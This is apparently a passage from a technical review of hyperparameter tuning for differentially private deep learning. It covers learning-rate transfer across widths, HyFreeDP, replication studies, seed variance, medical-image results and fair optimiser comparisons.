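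Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show why this scheme fails with DP-SGD. What matters for a layer is the spectral norm of its update, the largest factor by which the update matrix can stretch an input. The gradient of one image in a simple layer is a matrix of rank one, which stretches inputs in only one direction. After clipping, its spectral norm is the same at any width. The privacy noise acts in all directions, and for a layer with n₁ inputs and n₂ outputs its spectral norm is about

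$$\frac{\sigma}{B}\left(\sqrt{n_1}+\sqrt{n_2}\right).$$

Making the layers 64 times as wide therefore makes the noise eight times as strong relative to the gradient. No learning rate η can fix this, because η multiplies both. Lowering η to compensate for the noise makes the wide network learn too slowly, while keeping it the same leaves the noise too strong. In the experiments with clipping but no noise, the standard kind of transfer still worked after a small change to the formula for SGD.

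Their remedy is to make the two networks' noise-to-gradient ratios equal in each layer. The privacy budget fixes σ for the wide network, so the narrow one must train with more noise than its own budget would require. The input and output layers need a further correction because image size and the number of classes don't grow with the network. Each layer therefore gets its own clipping norm, and the squares of these norms add up to the same total as before.

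Wang and colleagues give an example with a five-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The wide version has 8,192 units in each hidden layer and the narrow one has 128. For ε = 2, batches of 500 and ten epochs, the accountant gives σ ≈ 1 for the wide network, and matching the ratios gives σ ≈ 6.9 for the narrow one. If the best learning rate found on the narrow network is 1, the wide network should use about 25 in the first layer, 0.86 in the three middle layers and 0.13 in the last.

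They tested the transfer by searching for the best learning rate at each width, with five random seeds and ε = 2 for the wide network. The table gives the average best base learning rates for the fully connected network.

| Hidden width | DP-SGD, standard | DP-SGD, adjusted | DP-Adam, standard | DP-Adam, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.35 | 0.085 | 0.00069 | 0.0012 |
| 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00046 | 0.0012 |
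| 8,192 | 0.063 | 0.13 | 0.00014 | 0.0021 |

As the network grew, the best learning rate fell more than fivefold without the adjustment but rose by less than a factor of two with it. At the largest width, the adjusted DP-SGD reached 41.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for standard DP-SGD tuned directly at that width. The best learning rate for a vision transformer also stayed nearly the same over a fivefold range of widths.

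These classifiers are weak. The transformer reached 30% to 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the optimiser, while De and colleagues got 65.9% at the same ε with a convolutional network. The experiments support the rule for η, but nobody has shown that it works for the networks people would choose.

The largest reduction in compute comes from work on language models. Wang and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on a model with 76 million weights and transferred them to one with 788 million, which in theory cuts the compute for each trial by 90%. In practice, the time per run fell from about 30 minutes to 11, or 63%. Small networks often use a GPU less efficiently.

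The stated ε doesn't include the search, but an appendix explains how to count it. A search on public data adds no privacy loss. If the search uses private data, the privacy loss from all the trials must be combined with that of the final run. The appendix gives no figures, but the worked example allows an estimate. The transfer requires extra noise in the narrow network (σ ≈ 6.9), so each trial has an ε of only about 0.15. Twenty trials would raise the total ε from 2 to roughly 2.2.

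The rule covers width, and it also covers batch size if σ/B and the number of steps are held constant. It doesn't cover depth, so it can't convert a setting for a 16-layer network into one for a 40-layer network. Wang and colleagues expect that extending the rule to depth will be hard because noise accumulates from layer to layer, and they leave open whether a depth rule exists.

The theory also assumes that noise dominates the gradient in every layer. When noise is negligible, the rules for clipping without noise apply, but there is no theory for the range in between. Image training with large batches could easily fall in that range. In De and colleagues' run at ε = 8, the noise in one of the widest layers has a spectral norm of about 0.05, which is plausibly close to that layer's share of the average gradient.

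### Setting the learning rate during training

Another option is to run no trials for η at all and let the training run find it. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* describes a method called HyFreeDP that does this by measuring the error at a few points along the direction of the next update. Every few steps, it does the following:

1. Compute the noisy update as usual, with automatic clipping, so that C needs no tuning either.
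2. Measure the average error on the batch at three places: at the current weights, after the planned step, and after the same step in the opposite direction.
3. Limit each image's error to a maximum and add noise to the three averages.
4. Fit a parabola through them, and use the learning rate at its lowest point.

Suppose the noisy error is 2.00 at the current weights, 1.94 after the planned step and 2.10 after the opposite one. The parabola through these values has its minimum at twice the planned step, so η doubles. Using the new value in later updates is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

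Measuring the errors uses very little of the privacy budget. Each measured error is a single number, which stays accurate even with a lot of noise, while the noise in a gradient affects millions of weights. HyFreeDP uses about 1% of the budget on the errors, so the noise in the gradients has to rise by at most 1%. It also adjusts the maximum for each image's error automatically, using the noisy errors from the previous measurement.

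The paper fine-tunes vision transformers on five image datasets. These are the accuracies at ε = 1 when all the weights of ViT-Small, the smaller model, are trained. The grid search tried five learning rates, and its ε doesn't account for the search. Prodigy is a method from non-private training that sets the learning rate automatically.

| Dataset | Grid search, not counted | HyFreeDP | Private search | Prodigy |
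|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 96.4% | 93.0% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 78.2% | 74.6% | 0.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 91.2% | 34.6% | 15.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 67.0% | 74.7% | 28.2% | 1.9% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 70.4% | 68.0% | 19.1% | 1.2% |

HyFreeDP comes within 2.4 points of the grid search on every dataset and beats it on two. The grid search kept η constant, while HyFreeDP can change it during the run. HyFreeDP typically raised η at first and then lowered it. Prodigy fails because it estimates the distance to the solution from gradients that are mostly noise. It worked much better when only a small share of the weights were updated.

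The comparison with private search is less convincing. That baseline kept 85% of the budget for the final run, so at ε = 3 it should do at least as well as a tuned run at ε = 1. But on SVHN it reached only 48.8% accuracy at ε = 3, while the grid search reached 89.9% at ε = 1. The baseline must have used poor learning rates or had some other problem, so its result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a private search loses.

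The extra measurements add little training time. For the vision transformers, training took 4% to 9% longer when HyFreeDP updated η every five steps, and 2% to 8% longer when it updated every ten.

Despite its name, HyFreeDP still has hyperparameters. The batch size, the number of steps, the weight decay and Adam's own settings stay at defaults, which the paper treats as safe to choose without looking at the data. The number of steps and the batch size matter a great deal when training from scratch, but all the experiments start from pre-trained networks. Even then, one fine-tuning method on a language model needed a starting learning rate ten times the usual default. HyFreeDP also shares automatic clipping's weakness on rare and difficult classes.

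### Tuning on public data or copying defaults

A search on public images uses none of the privacy budget, however many trials it takes. It also removes the main objection to Sander and colleagues' tiny batches, since public images don't need protection. The public trials should use the σ/B and T planned for the private run. Because those values depend on the number of private images, the public dataset can be a different size.

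Researchers can also use public results to choose a network. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned four pre-trained networks on five image datasets at ε = 1. The network with the highest published ImageNet accuracy did best on all five, so they advise choosing a network by its ImageNet accuracy instead of comparing several on private data.

Copying published settings also saves the compute, but one default rarely suits every task. Mohapatra and colleagues simplified DP-Adam so that its learning rate can be set without data, and this version worked on their small models. When Panda and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, it reached 79% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 87% for their linear rule. The simplified DP-Adam scored lower even though they had tuned its number of epochs without counting the privacy loss.

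Borrowed settings work well only if the two tasks are similar. A hospital can check that the image size, number of classes and network are similar, but it can't determine the gradient norms for its own scans without using those scans. A reasonable compromise is to borrow every setting except η, then either choose η with a few private trials at small ε or set it automatically during training.

| Approach | Compute saved | Privacy cost of the search | Where it breaks |
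|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller B and σ (Sander and colleagues) | up to 128 times fewer gradients per trial | prohibitive on private images, none on public ones | no similar public data |
| Random subset (Koskela and Kulkarni) | 6 to 8 times fewer gradients for the whole search | well below a full private search at small ε, less of a saving at ε = 8 | Adam needs a different rule, and it failed on ImageNet |
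| Trials at small ε (Panda and colleagues) | 7 runs instead of about 100 | lowers the final run from ε = 1 to 0.88 | hard datasets with a total ε below about 0.5 |
| Narrow network (Wang and colleagues) | 90% per trial in theory and 63% in time, on a text model | none on public data, probably small on private data | changes of depth, or noise that doesn't dominate |
| Automatic η (HyFreeDP) | all trials for η, for 2% to 9% more time on image networks | about 1% of the budget | B, T and weight decay still need choosing |
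| Public data or published defaults | all private trials | none | private images that differ too much |

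## Do tuning lessons carry over to other datasets and models?

Borrowed settings and rules of thumb save tuning trials only if they work outside the experiments that produced them. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and a single family of networks, often from people trying to set a record. Three studies have tested these lessons more widely. Some of the failures they report probably come from settings that nobody retuned, so the results may be less discouraging than they look.

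### Six common claims about settings

In *R+R*, Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe (2024) condensed earlier papers' claims about DP-SGD's settings into six conjectures and tested them in a new experiment. They evaluated 3,822 combinations of settings, drawing the batch size, number of epochs, learning rate and clipping norm independently at random for each, then calculating σ from the privacy budget. Varying all four at once shows whether the best value of one depends on another, which changing them one at a time can't show.

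The experiments used four image datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, which has ten classes from ImageNet) and two text datasets. The six architectures were a small convolutional network designed for private training, two ResNets, a DenseNet and two recurrent text networks. The privacy budgets were ε = 3, 5 and 7.5 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and only 7.5 for the other datasets.

| Conjecture | Replicated? |
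|---|---|
| Batch size is the most important setting | no |
| A larger batch raises accuracy | no |
| The effect of batch size depends on other settings | no |
| The number of epochs has a significant effect | for images, not for text |
| The effect of C depends on η | yes |
| The effect of η depends on C | yes |

To measure importance, they fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from the settings, then calculated how much of the variation in accuracy was due to each setting and each interaction between settings.

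| Source of variation | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | CIFAR-100 and ImageNette | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η alone | 23.2% | 23.2% | 28.1% |
| Clipping norm C alone | 24.0% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| Interaction of η and C | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Epochs alone | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Batch size alone | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Interaction of batch size and epochs | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The learning rate η and the clipping norm C together explain about 60% of the variation on every kind of task. For images, their product ηC was roughly constant across the best combinations, as the algebra of the standard update predicts. For text, this held only partly. With the form of the update that divides by C, the clipping norm would probably explain much less of the variation.

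These shares also depend on how widely each setting varied. Both η and C ranged from 0.00001 to 10, so many runs probably learned almost nothing, and any setting that can ruin a run will look important. The batch size was drawn uniformly from 16 to the whole dataset, so about 92% of the draws on CIFAR-10 were above 4,096. For batches that large, with the number of epochs chosen separately, the total noise σ√T hardly depends on the batch size, so one would expect a weak effect based on the privacy accounting. The experiment is good evidence against batch size being the most important setting, but it provides little evidence about increasing it from 256 to 4,096, which helped De and colleagues.

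Batch size changed the predicted accuracy on images by at most 4% of the gap between the worst and best runs. If that gap is 50 points, 4% is 2 points, which is still useful at the end of a search. The effect also varied by dataset and model. Batches below 10,000 did worse on CIFAR-10 and better on SVHN. On the harder image datasets, the ResNet and DenseNet did best with batches below 5,000, while the small convolutional network did best at around 20,000.

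More epochs raised predicted accuracy by about 15% of the range on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, levelling off at 300 epochs. On the harder image datasets, the gain was about 9% and peaked at 175 epochs. The number of epochs also interacted modestly with the learning rate on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where short runs did better with large learning rates and long runs with small ones. Morsbach and colleagues say earlier work had not observed this. The interaction fits the theory that, under a fixed budget, the best learning rate for DP-SGD falls in proportion to the number of steps.

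They found no meaningful difference between privacy budgets, but they tested none below ε = 3. Most of the evidence that a larger clipping norm can help comes from stricter budgets.

### Which published gains survive

Bao and Bindschaedler asked a different question: whether 11 methods that claimed record results still help in new settings. They could reproduce results consistent with all 11 papers. On other datasets, networks or budgets, they count seven methods as delivering what they promised:

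- large batches with more noise (Dörmann and colleagues)
- a different order of layers (Sander and colleagues)
- several altered copies of each image (De and colleagues)
- mixing the altered copies of an image with each other (a method by Bao, Bindschaedler and others)
- fine-tuning a small selected share of the weights (Luo and colleagues)
- hand-designed features (Tramèr and Boneh)
- pre-training on randomly generated images (Tang and colleagues).

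This count is somewhat generous. In a significance test on three runs, Luo and colleagues' method showed no clear gain over its baseline (p = 0.67). On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects in 256 classes, it reached 42.6%, while training only the last layer reached 80.7%.

The count also undervalues two of the four methods that missed the list, automatic clipping and mixed ghost clipping, because their main benefits are less tuning and less memory. On one vision transformer, Bao and Bindschaedler found 95.1% accuracy with mixed ghost clipping and 97.3% with basic clipping. But both methods compute the same clipped gradients, so the gap must come from the code or some other setting.

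The other two methods fit the usual pattern, in which gains don't carry over to new settings. Cattan and colleagues fine-tuned only the first and last layers, which did no better than fine-tuning the last layer alone on most of six datasets. In the new tests at ε = 8, Klause and colleagues' extra normalisation step raised the accuracy of a plain WRN-16-4 from 71.7% to 72.7%, but lowered that of a version with better-ordered layers from 74.1% to 73.0%. Their record of 82.5% on CIFAR-10 without extra images came from a single run, and they did not publish the code.

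The altered copies gave the clearest gain, raising accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8% at ε = 8. The gain shrank to 3.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.2 points at ε = 0.1. The best layer order gained 2.4 points over Bao and Bindschaedler's baseline order at ε = 8 and only 0.2 at ε = 1. The 5% to 10% boost they describe is relative to the two worst orders they tried.

All these runs used batches of 4,096, C = 1 and 200 epochs, or about 2,440 steps. That length suits ε = 8, but De and colleagues' best run at ε = 1 took 875 steps. Some of the shrinkage at small ε may therefore come from runs that were too long for the privacy budget.

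### How much luck a random seed adds

Every training run depends on a random seed, which determines the starting weights, the batches and, in private training, the noise. Bao and Bindschaedler trained WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds at each privacy budget. At ε = 8, accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, compared with 0.68 without privacy. Accuracy varied far less when fine-tuning a vision transformer, with standard deviations of 0.05 points at ε = 8 and 0.23 at ε = 0.5.

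They then used the fine-tuning results to simulate a dishonest researcher. The "new method" was the best three of ten runs, and the "baseline" was three random runs of the same method. Under a common rule of thumb, a method is considered better if the error bars, one standard deviation each way, don't overlap. At the private budgets, this rule led to a false improvement in 36% to 40% of 1,000 simulations. A paired t-test did so in 15% to 19%, compared with the 5% expected from honest choices.

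An honest hyperparameter search has much the same effect. Suppose someone tries 25 equally good settings once each, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.93 points between runs. The best score will be about 1.8 points above the true average. If the baseline is run only once, the new method will appear to win by that much on average, even if it is no better.

Selecting a seed is also a privacy problem, because the guarantee requires noise that nobody can predict. An attacker who knows how the researcher picked the seed knows something about the noise.

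### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

Mokhtari and colleagues tried De and colleagues' techniques on medical images, the kind of data that private training is meant for. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, labelled here for five conditions. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of retinas, graded by the severity of diabetic damage. The researchers measured performance on both datasets by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%.

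They added the techniques in the same order as De and colleagues, at ε = 3. Most of their models were small classifiers trained on fixed features from CLIP, a family of networks trained on captioned web images. The table gives results for the one model that could use every technique, a small convolutional network trained on Tramèr and Boneh's hand-designed features.

| Technique added | CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | CheXpert (AUC) | EyePACS (AUC) |
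|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 79.2% | 57.1% |
| Best normalisation | 68.3% | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| Batch size 4,096 instead of 1,024 | 66.5% | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| Weight standardisation | 69.0% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Altered copies of each image | 69.2% | 81.4% | 65.7% |
| Running average of the weights | 68.1% | 82.2% | 66.7% |

Normalisation clearly carries over. The other techniques gave mixed results, as they did for the CLIP models. The larger batch improved results for five of seven models on CheXpert but worsened them for five of seven on EyePACS, one of them by 4.5 points. Adding altered copies of the images changed the medical results by at most 0.7 points in either direction. The running average helped some models by up to 2.6 points and slightly hurt others.

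Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 doesn't transfer to medical images, but the medical images can't be the whole reason for the failures. In their own CIFAR-10 results, the larger batch and the running average both lowered this model's accuracy, even though De and colleagues developed the recipe on that dataset.

Mokhtari and colleagues' results probably differ from those of De and colleagues partly because of tuning. Mokhtari and colleagues searched only over the clipping norm, keeping Adam's learning rate at 0.001 and training for 20 epochs throughout, whereas De and colleagues retuned the learning rate and σ after every change.

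Batch size shows how this can mislead. With 20 epochs on EyePACS, raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 cuts the run from about 690 steps to 170. The total noise σ√T stays about the same, so the model just gets a quarter of the updates. In theory, the best η for an adaptive optimiser should double when the number of steps falls to a quarter, but here it did not change. CheXpert is six times as large, so it still had about 1,100 steps at 4,096. Mokhtari and colleagues suggest the same cause, and report that larger batches helped on EyePACS with the hand-designed features when they allowed more epochs.

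It's harder to say why the altered copies helped so little. De and colleagues trained all the layers for around 200 epochs, while most of these models kept their features fixed and trained for 20 epochs. The alterations may also suit X-rays poorly, since flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

Panda and colleagues advise choosing a pre-trained network by its ImageNet accuracy, but whether this works seems to depend on the dataset. When only the last layer was trained, at ε = 1, a large CLIP network scored 77.3% on CheXpert, compared with 75.0% for a Wide-ResNet pre-trained on downsized ImageNet images. On EyePACS, a dataset of retinal images, the CLIP network scored 63.4% and the Wide-ResNet 67.7%. The CLIP network has the higher ImageNet accuracy, so following the advice would have meant choosing the worse network for EyePACS.

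### The same X-rays with different settings tuned

Berrada and colleagues had already got much better results on CheXpert. They took an NFNet-F0, a 72-million-weight network designed to work without batch normalisation, pre-trained it on 14 million public photographs, and then fine-tuned it with differential privacy.

| CheXpert model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F0 (Berrada and colleagues) | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
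| Wide-ResNet, all layers (Mokhtari and colleagues) | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Two-layer classifier on CLIP features (Mokhtari and colleagues) | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

Their tuning was almost the reverse of Mokhtari and colleagues'. They carefully tuned the noise multiplier, and with it the length of the run, but chose not to tune the clipping norm, which matters less in the divided update they used. They also found that private runs needed more epochs than non-private ones.

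The two fully fine-tuned networks are 2.4 points apart without privacy, 6.6 at ε = 8 and 7.9 at ε = 1. This widening gap suggests that tuning plays a part, because a better network alone would more easily explain a constant gap. But stronger pre-training also tends to reduce the accuracy lost to privacy, and the Wide-ResNet was pre-trained on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Retuning its learning rate and number of epochs on CheXpert would show how much of the gap remains.

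The EyePACS results show a similar warning sign. The fully fine-tuned Wide-ResNet scored 69.3% at ε = 1 and 79.2% at ε = 3, but only 80.8% at ε = 8. A 10-point jump followed by a plateau suggests that the shared settings were a poor fit for ε = 1. Even without privacy, this network reached only 83.6%, far below the 95.1% in the literature, which means much of the shortfall has other causes.

Berrada and colleagues' approach also worked on three other datasets. At ε = 8, the best private model was 1.6 points behind the same network trained without privacy on MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray collection (79.5% against 81.1% AUC). It was 2.6 points behind on Places-365, a dataset of scene photographs, and 1.4 points behind on ImageNet, where a larger network pre-trained on JFT-4B reached 88.5%. They still tuned hyperparameters within this approach, so the results support reusing the tuning method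 rather than specific hyperparameter values.

They also checked whether private training worsened predictions for some patients more than others, which clipping might do if a minority has longer gradients. On MIMIC-CXR, they compared AUC across groups defined by age, sex and race, averaging over 20 runs. The differences between groups were about as large with privacy at ε = 8 as without it. They found more variation in the results for small groups and advise repeating the check for each application.

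### What a fair comparison of optimisers needs

The same problem affects papers that propose new optimisers. Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut (2026), in *DP-MacAdam*, combine Adam with a form of adaptive clipping that shifts and rescales each coordinate of the gradient before clipping it. They gave DP-SGD a learning rate of 0.1 and every other method 0.001, at all budgets. On CIFAR-10 they trained a five-layer network for five epochs with batches of 512, and got these accuracies:

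| ε | σ | DP-SGD | DP-Adam | DP-MacAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.40 | 0.5 | 43.8% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| 2.45 | 0.8 | 43.7% | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.66 | 1.5 | 43.6% | 49.9% | 48.5% |

Tripling the noise barely changed DP-SGD's accuracy, so something else must be limiting it, most likely a learning rate that is too low. The formula ησ√T/B gives noise of only 0.002 to 0.006 in each weight for these runs, compared with about 0.145 for De and colleagues' tuned runs. The ideal value may differ between the networks, but probably not by a factor of 20 or more. Tramèr and Boneh's best learning rates for the same batch size convert to 0.25 and 0.5 in this form of the update, and such a short run would probably need an even higher rate.

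The 15-point lead over DP-SGD at ε = 10.40 therefore mostly reflects an untuned baseline. AdaClip, the older adaptive clipping method, did even worse. It uses a plain SGD update but was run with the learning rate of 0.001 meant for Adam, and it scored 10% at the two strictest privacy budgets, the same as guessing.

The comparison with DP-Adam is more informative, since 0.001 is a sensible default for it. DP-MacAdam beat it by 0.3 to 1.2 points at four budgets and lost by 1.4 points at the strictest. But DP-MacAdam has two limits of its own on the estimated gradient variance, and Tasnim and colleagues set them to very different values for MNIST and CIFAR-10, while they kept C = 1 for DP-Adam on both. If they chose the limits by trying several values, they tuned DP-MacAdam but not the methods they compared it with.

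A fair comparison gives every method the same number of trials at each privacy budget, including trials for settings that only the new method has. The search ranges must be wide enough that no method's best setting is at the edge. If the claim is that a method works without tuning, its defaults have to be fixed on other datasets first, and the baselines need equally good defaults. Plotting the best accuracy against the number of trials would show how the methods compare with and without tuning. If the search counts towards ε, the methods should have the same total privacy budget, which can change the ranking, as it did in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

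The model then needs retraining with the winning settings and new seeds, because the best score in a search is partly luck. Bao and Bindschaedler's rule is to run each method about 16/d² times, where d is the difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.93 points, detecting a 3-point gain takes two runs of each method, a 1-point gain about 14, and a half-point gain about 55. Fine-tuning needs far fewer because its results vary less. Tasnim and colleagues used five seeds, but averaging over seeds can't correct a badly chosen learning rate.

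They also used the same privacy accountant, σ, batch size and number of epochs for all methods, so their values of ε are comparable. A baseline accuracy copied from an older paper may not be comparable, because that paper may have used a looser accountant. Results also depend on the software. Bao and Bindschaedler put the difference between the JAX and PyTorch versions of De and colleagues' recipe at 1 to 2 points, which is more than the gain reported for many new optimisers. The baseline should therefore be rerun in the same code as the new method.
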